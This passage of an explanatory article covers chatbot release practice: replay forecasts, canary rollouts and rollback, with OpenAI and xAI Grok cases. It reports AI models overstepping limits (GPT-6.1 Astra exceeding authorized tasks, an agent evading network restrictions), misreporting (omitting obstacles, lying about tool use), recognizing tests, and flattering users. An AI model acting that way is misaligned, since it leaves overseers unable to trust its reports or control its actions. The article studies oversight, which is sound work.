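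Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made it hard to do better than assuming no change. The simulation came closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 cases where a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Large changes matter most to a release team, but the team can't know beforehand which rates will change.

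Another limitation is that Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the new forecasts. But anyone deciding whether to launch GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not convincingly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

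The April forecasts beat the difficult prompts. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected mistakes in the figures for both simpler methods, which weakened the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). They no longer treat that result as confirmation. They deserve credit for publishing each stage, since one of the mistakes had favored their own method.

### What the simulation missed

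The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the behaviors.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
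| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation's forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, but its forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exactly right.

Five of the 20 behaviors became more than twice as common with GPT-5.4: hate, extremist content, encouraging emotional reliance and the two that involve tools. The simulation forecast a doubling from GPT-5.2's actual rate only for lying about tools. A release team that had decided to stop for any doubling would have been warned about one of the five. Simulating both models would cancel some of the errors they share, but the simulated rate of hate still less than doubled, from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000.

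Williams and colleagues traced the errors by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates in live use. Theirs did not, and the gap accounted for most of the largest errors. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live product. This estimate is encouraging, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix worked.

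Changes in what people ask are harder to eliminate through engineering. The rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from edits to the system prompt and other adjustments after launch. The variation is another reason to run a canary and its control at the same time.

The search for unlisted faults has succeeded once, in hindsight. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. They call this limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behavior. An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. The researchers infer that no new misbehavior occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes that the audit detects every kind of fault that appears at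 least ten times in the sample.

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users sent 20 messages a week, a fault at that rate would still occur 80,000 times a week. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting the rate for the skewed sample, but they leave this to future work.

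OpenAI already uses replays in its published safety reports. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the process "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. The replay suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives, and said it would investigate further. That may well be right, but a team that knows its forecasts are sometimes badly wrong can also explain away a correct warning. OpenAI says that replays have informed its release decisions, but doesn't name any of those decisions.

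### Whether a replay would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o

The 20 behaviors that Williams and colleagues list in their appendix do not include sycophancy, flattery or tone. Several concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or presenting uncertain information as certain. The closest to GPT-4o's flattery are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The simulation forecast a slight fall in both, but both became more common with GPT-5.4. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that a replay would have caught the flattery, and its results on the closest behaviors are discouraging.

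Replaying past conversations might still have worked, because flattery was visible in single replies and was probably far more common than anything in the table, so the limit on detecting rare faults would not have mattered. OpenAI says the method can measure any property of a model's behavior. In April 2025, it could have taken conversations with GG, the version then in use, had both GG and HH write new replies, and counted how often each flattered the user. It could have done the same for all the candidates its engineers built and dropped the most flattering ones before the A/B tests.

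To detect sycophancy in a replay, OpenAI would have needed an AI judge to grade replies for it, which its release process lacked. The same judge could have graded the replies from the A/B test, but a replay would have produced replies earlier and without exposing anyone to the new model.

Replaying GG's conversations would also have meant comparing HH with a baseline that was already flattering. When GG had praised a user's plan earlier in a conversation, HH would have continued from that praise, and GG's new reply might have been effusive too. OpenAI could have reduced this effect by replaying only the first message of each conversation, but the test would then have missed everything that happens later.

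### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with users. For example, a flattering model might give candid answers whenever a prompt looks like a test of sycophancy. A canary release avoids this problem because the model is talking with real users.

To test whether a model can tell replayed conversations from real ones, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. The model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or seeking help with schoolwork.

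This was an easy case for the replay because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in those conversations. A candidate model normally continues a conversation that another model started, and it may notice the change in style. The experiment also tested whether the model could spot a replay when asked, which is different from wondering about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 rarely wondered unprompted, and its written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones.

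Results for later models are less reassuring, at least in programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but several models had produced that work, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

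Coding is harder to replay than conversation because the model acts on files and networks. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another language model simulated its tools' responses. When a judge had to pick which of two recordings was real, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply says that models often start to suspect they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, even in real work.

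In the replay, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, 34 compared with 73. The gap was slightly larger among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, so awareness of testing probably doesn't explain the gap, unless Astra recognized tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. Replays still seem harder for models to recognize as tests than conventional tests are. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra in environments it had built, found signs that Astra knew it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples.

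OpenAI tests separately for slow or cumulative harms. Its reports on GPT-5.5 and Astra include long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a program plays the user. Unlike the recorded user in a replay, the program can respond to what the new model says. But OpenAI designs these simulated users to be difficult, so the results don't show how often ordinary people would encounter a fault.

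### Public conversations and outside checks

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats without identifying details. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average of 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with recent private data. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

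Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the public WildChat conversations about as often as in real use, even though the original chats came from models that predated the habit. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal a new model's own faults. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for faults linked to tools and multi-step tasks as for other faults. About two-thirds of the chats also had at most two user messages, so WildChat would suit a test for crude flattery better than one for flattery that builds up slowly.

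Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to judge. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold without that reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error increased most, roughly tripling, for judgments of whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

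Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for any misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

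An outside group could use the same approach to measure sycophancy in successive versions of a chatbot. Researchers already look for faults in old conversations from WildChat. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, analyzes 100,000 of them. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) uses a larger collection, WildChat-4.8M. But outsiders can normally test a model only after its release, so they could document a regression without preventing it. They may also miss faults caused by ChatGPT's system prompt or other parts of the product, which may be absent when they test the model through a programming interface.

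No independent group appears to have replicated OpenAI's forecasts, and a full replication would need private conversations from both before and after a release. The closest outside evidence comes from a related method used by the digital bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank tests new versions of its customer service chatbots in conversations with simulated customers, in batches of 100 that take less than ten minutes. These tests revealed changes for the worse in behavior and a faulty server setting before customers encountered them. Nubank doesn't expect the simulation to match real use perfectly, and it still decides what to deploy based on how real customers fare.

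## Which changes must pass a rollout, who can stop it, and what rollback saves

A replay or a canary release protects users only if a change has to go through it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok twice began posting irrelevant or offensive political remarks after changes to its instructions. In May, someone bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. In July, an update to other software accidentally changed the instructions.

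### The Grok prompt edit of May 2025

Grok replies publicly to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one that VentureBeat cites about why business software is hard to replace. xAI said the edit violated its policies but didn't say who made it. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident that February.

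xAI's statement doesn't say who noticed the fault or when it ended. Users and journalists shared screenshots, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the remarks stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained. It then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to have a team respond to bad answers around the clock.

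A small first stage would almost certainly have exposed this fault if anyone had read the replies. According to VentureBeat, Grok made the remarks in nearly every thread. Even if only one reply in five had contained them, a person reading 20 replies would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one. That person wouldn't have needed a control group or a theory of good character to recognize that remarks about South Africa were out of place in a reply to a question about software.

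But whoever bypassed the review could probably have bypassed a first stage too, if nothing but a written policy required it. xAI could have enforced the stage by configuring its servers to reject any prompt that the release system hadn't already tried on a small group, and by requiring two people to approve any exception.

### The Grok code update of July 2025

xAI's account of the July incident, which a web page titled *groks instructies* reproduces, describes a less obvious route. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that runs before a post reaches the Grok bot. The update added a set of outdated instructions to the text the model read. These told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of a post, and that it should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". When people had posted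 hate speech in a thread, Grok tended to reinforce it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes antisemitic replies in which the chatbot at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's staff saw bad responses on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. So at least three hours passed between noticing the fault and stopping it, two months after the company had promised a round-the-clock team. In a statement quoted by CBS News, xAI also credited X's users with helping it to identify problems quickly.

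xAI says it tests Grok's behavior before releasing changes. The tests it describes in detail are for new models, which it evaluates first on their own and then with Grok's prompt and tools. The July fault didn't come from a new model, and xAI doesn't say whether the code update went through any of these tests. A reviewer reading the added instructions might not have objected to all of them either. xAI found the harmful lines by experiment, and one was the harmless-sounding request for engaging, human replies.

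A first stage would have had a good chance of revealing the July fault, though less than for the May fault. The July fault depended on what other people had posted, so many ordinary requests for fact-checking may have received normal answers. If one reply in 100 was offensive, someone reading 20 would have had only an 18% chance of seeing one, and would have had to read about 300 for a 95% chance. An AI judge could have read thousands, and praise for Hitler is much easier to recognize than excessive encouragement. xAI disabled Grok because of "increased abusive usage". People were apparently using the bot more because it misbehaved, so engagement metrics might have misled the team.

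Public replies also make it harder to keep a canary and its control separate. Google warns that a canary's response can change a user's next request, which may then go to the control. On X, a reply from the new version becomes part of a thread that the old version may read and imitate. xAI would therefore have to assign versions by thread, rather than by request or user.

An easier check, which doesn't require judging the replies, is to compare the complete text that the model receives under the old and new code. This comparison would have immediately shown xAI the added instructions. Publishing the system prompt doesn't provide this check, because other code can add instructions that are not in the published file.

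The published prompts let outsiders question xAI's explanation. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* cites public logs showing that, on the night of 8 July, xAI removed a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect speech. xAI blamed the outdated instructions and didn't mention this line. If the line contributed, a deliberate edit by xAI caused part of the fault. Testing each set of instructions separately on the same threads would have shown how much each one mattered.

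### Deciding what must go through the stages

The Grok incidents are the best evidence for the claim that standard release practice catches semantic regressions, because both faults were crude and neither took weeks to develop. MLOps Community concludes that companies should treat prompts like models, deploy them progressively and use metrics to decide when to roll back. The July incident shows that the code that assembles the prompt needs the same treatment. A safe rule would require a staged rollout for any change, however small, to the text a model reads, the model itself, or how the serving software turns the model's calculations into words.

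The rule needs an exception for emergencies. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its flattery, a compulsory week at 5% of users would have left everyone else with the flattery for that week. A company can safely let engineers return at once to a version that has already passed the stages. A newly written fix is another untested change, so it should still go to a small group first, for long enough for staff to read some replies.

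### OpenAI's commitments after the GPT-4o update

Expert testers of OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update sensed a problem, but the company overruled them. In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. It said hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

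OpenAI planned to sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before launch and give direct feedback. Unlike a thumbs-down, their comments can describe a fault that no metric covers. But people who sign up to test chatbots probably differ from people who ask one about a failing marriage, so an alpha phase is better for discovering faults than for measuring them.

The release of GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 tested the promise that a model's behavior could block its launch. OpenAI released the model despite inconclusive signs that it handled emotional reliance worse. The clearest case of a blocked release came ten months later.

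### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, or didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

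Internal tests stopped this release, apparently without any canary of ChatGPT users. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the article doesn't name. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the model was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task became difficult. A model that keeps going when it meets obstacles is more useful, but it may also be more likely to get past them in ways nobody authorized. Users in an A/B test might well have preferred the new model because it finished more tasks.

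Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI kept the base model for later versions. The company planned to look for the root cause and reward the correct behavior in further training.

The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over honesty, which is part of what it promised in 2025. A charming chatbot with poor judgment would be a harder test of that promise. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra included measured results from safety evaluations, while the GPT-4o testers had mainly their own impressions to set against favorable user data. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside websites that summer, so a model that exceeded its authority was an obvious security risk.

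### What OpenAI released instead

In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the new model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within its assigned scope and to be honest about limitations and obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short on two similar qualities.

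GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI had scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. Yet the new models had a similar weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, a model with this fault might fail to open two of twelve invoices, then report a total without saying that two were left out. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI was investigating the causes of the omissions when it released the models.

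This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra but less honest than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. It also had benefits to weigh against the omissions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But unless a company publishes its "bar," to use Jain's word, before a test, outsiders can't tell whether a released model met it or the company moved it.

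GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. That may make internal tests like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra less reliable, which is a reason to keep checking honesty in live use too.

### Three rules for deciding on a release

A company needs a rule for deciding from its evidence whether to release a change. It could release whatever users prefer, release only if no guardrail metric worsens beyond a preset margin, or let experts veto a release. Each rule has different drawbacks.

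| Rule | Faults it lets through | Good releases it stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | Flattery and other faults that people enjoy | Corrections that people dislike | Usually the length of one A/B test |
| Guardrail metrics | Faults that nobody measures | Harmless changes, if samples are small or metrics numerous | The time needed to grade enough conversations |
| Expert veto | Faults too rare or slow for the experts to notice | Changes that only the experts dislike | The time needed to investigate each objection |

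The guardrail rule can mean blocking a release only when the data show that it is worse, or approving a release only when the data rule out a rise larger than the margin. Suppose the old version flatters users in 10% of conversations and the margin is two percentage points. The team grades 680 conversations per group and tests only for rises, accepting a 5% risk of error. The first reading would let through about two-thirds of updates that raise flattery to 12%, while the second would hold back about two-thirds of updates that don't change flattery.

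With 2,800 conversations per group, the team would miss just under a quarter of such harmful updates under the lenient version of the rule, or hold back about a fifth of harmless ones under the strict version. The strict rule needs even more data when it covers many metrics. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of 12 independent guardrails, it has a 7% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance to 99% per guardrail would take about 7,100 conversations per group in this example, and 89% of harmless updates would then pass all 12. Large services have enough conversations to use the strict rule for common faults, but small ones will often have to accept the lenient rule or a wider margin.

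Google's chapter on canaries warns that noisy measures can lead operators to disable or ignore the process. That is a reason to choose a few important guardrails and set their margins before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch can find a reason to dismiss any warning.

Experts with a veto will also object to some harmless updates, but the resulting delays can be short. Imagine that ten of every 100 updates are harmful, and that testers object to 80% of the harmful updates and 20% of the harmless ones. They would object to 26 updates, 18 of them harmless. If each objection led to a one-week investigation, the average delay would be less than two days per update. Canceling all 26 would do more damage, because the 18 harmless updates would be lost. A veto therefore works best as a power to hold a release until someone has explained the objection, rather than to reject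 it permanently on a feeling.

The best arrangement probably combines the rules. Guardrails protect against known faults, experts can hold a release over problems the guardrails don't cover, and user preference decides between versions that have passed both checks. Under this arrangement, the experts would have stopped GPT-4o's update, provided the product team couldn't overrule them to meet a launch date.

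### How quickly someone can stop it

A person with the authority to stop a rollout must also be available and able to act fast. In July 2025, xAI took at least three hours to stop Grok's offensive replies after noticing them. OpenAI had a similar delay during training, not a release. Mint reports that when an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes.

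Pausing a rollout should need less agreement than continuing it. An on-call engineer could pause it alone, and the release team could decide later whether to resume. An unnecessary pause keeps most users on the old version for a few more hours, but if nobody available has the authority to pause, a serious fault can reach everyone and last overnight.

### How much exposure staging saves

Google's handbook treats the damage from a fault as proportional to the traffic exposed to it. For a chatbot, one can count exposure in full-population days, each meaning that every user has the faulty version for a day. If a company needed four days after a full release to notice a fault and withdraw it, the exposure would be four full-population days.

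| Course of the release | Full-population days of exposure |
|---|---|
| All users for 4 days | 4 |
| 5% of users for 7 days, then caught | 0.35 |
| 5% of users for 7 days, missed, then all users for 4 days | 4.35 |

Catching a fault in the first stage cuts exposure by 91%, while missing it increases exposure by about 9%. If the stage catches a fraction q of faults, the average exposure is 0.35 + (1 − q) × 4, compared with 4 without staging. Staging therefore reduces average exposure if it catches more than 8.75% of faults. This assumes that the team doesn't become careless after a successful canary and take longer to notice a fault it missed.

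How much exposure a rollback prevents depends mostly on catching the fault before the large steps. In a rollout to 1% of users for a day, 10% for two days and 50% for two days, a fault caught at the end of the first step has caused the equivalent of 0.01 days of exposure for all users. That total rises to 0.21 days by the end of the second step and 1.21 days by the end of the third.

Staging's main drawback is that it delays good updates. Holding one at 5% of users for a week delays the improvement for the other 95%, which is equivalent to delaying it for everyone by 6.65 days. If one update in ten is harmful and the stage catches half of those, staging ten updates would delay improvements by about 60 days in total and prevent an average of 1.65 days of harm. The delay would be worthwhile only if a day of the harm was at least 36 times as bad as a day of the improvement was good. An update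 that encourages delusions may be that harmful, but one that uses too many exclamation marks probably isn't.

If one day at 5% caught the same share of harmful updates, the harm would have to be only about four times as bad. A large company can usually grade enough conversations to detect a common fault within a day, so quick grading makes staging much easier to justify. The same reasoning favors reserving long soak periods, which Anthropic promised for Claude Code, for changes that could plausibly do slow or serious harm.

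Counting exposure also gives every person's day with a faulty version the same weight, even though some failures do more harm than others. A chatbot that persuades one person to stop taking essential medicine may do more harm than one that irritates a million people with compliments. Google notes that its calculation covers service interruptions and leaves out the effects of incidents such as a data leak. Counting only users can also miss people who read the chatbot's replies. On X, many people who never tagged Grok could read its replies, so restricting the new version to 1% of users would have reduced the audience by less than 99%.

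### What rollback can't undo

Rollback stops new exposure to the faulty version, but it doesn't reverse decisions people have already made. If the woman with the food truck transferred her savings on Saturday, restoring the old version on Monday wouldn't return them. xAI began removing Grok's offensive posts, but readers had already seen them. A company that has recorded who had the faulty version can at least tell those users that the advice they received may have been unreliable.

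Old conversations also remain after a rollback. When a user resumes one, the restored model may continue in the faulty version's tone. If the product remembers past conversations, flattering judgments about a user's talents may carry over into new chats too. Engineers would have to find and exclude the affected text, which is harder than switching models. Before xAI restored Grok, it deleted the added instructions and ran simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the fault. A company could use similar simulations to check how a restored model handles conversations that the faulty one began.

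The earlier version may have faults of its own, as the earlier version of GPT-4o did after April 2025. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left GPT-6 Astra in use. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Keeping an old version avoids the new one's faults, but the company still has to decide whether the old version is safe enough to keep using.

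Some users may also have become attached to the version that the company withdraws. Based on OpenAI's 2025 figures, a random 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users would include about 60,000 people who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Not all of them would be attached to a particular version, but those who are could be distressed by its sudden removal, even if its personality had been bad for them. Rolling back early from a small group is easier than rolling back late from everyone, because fewer people have had time to become attached.
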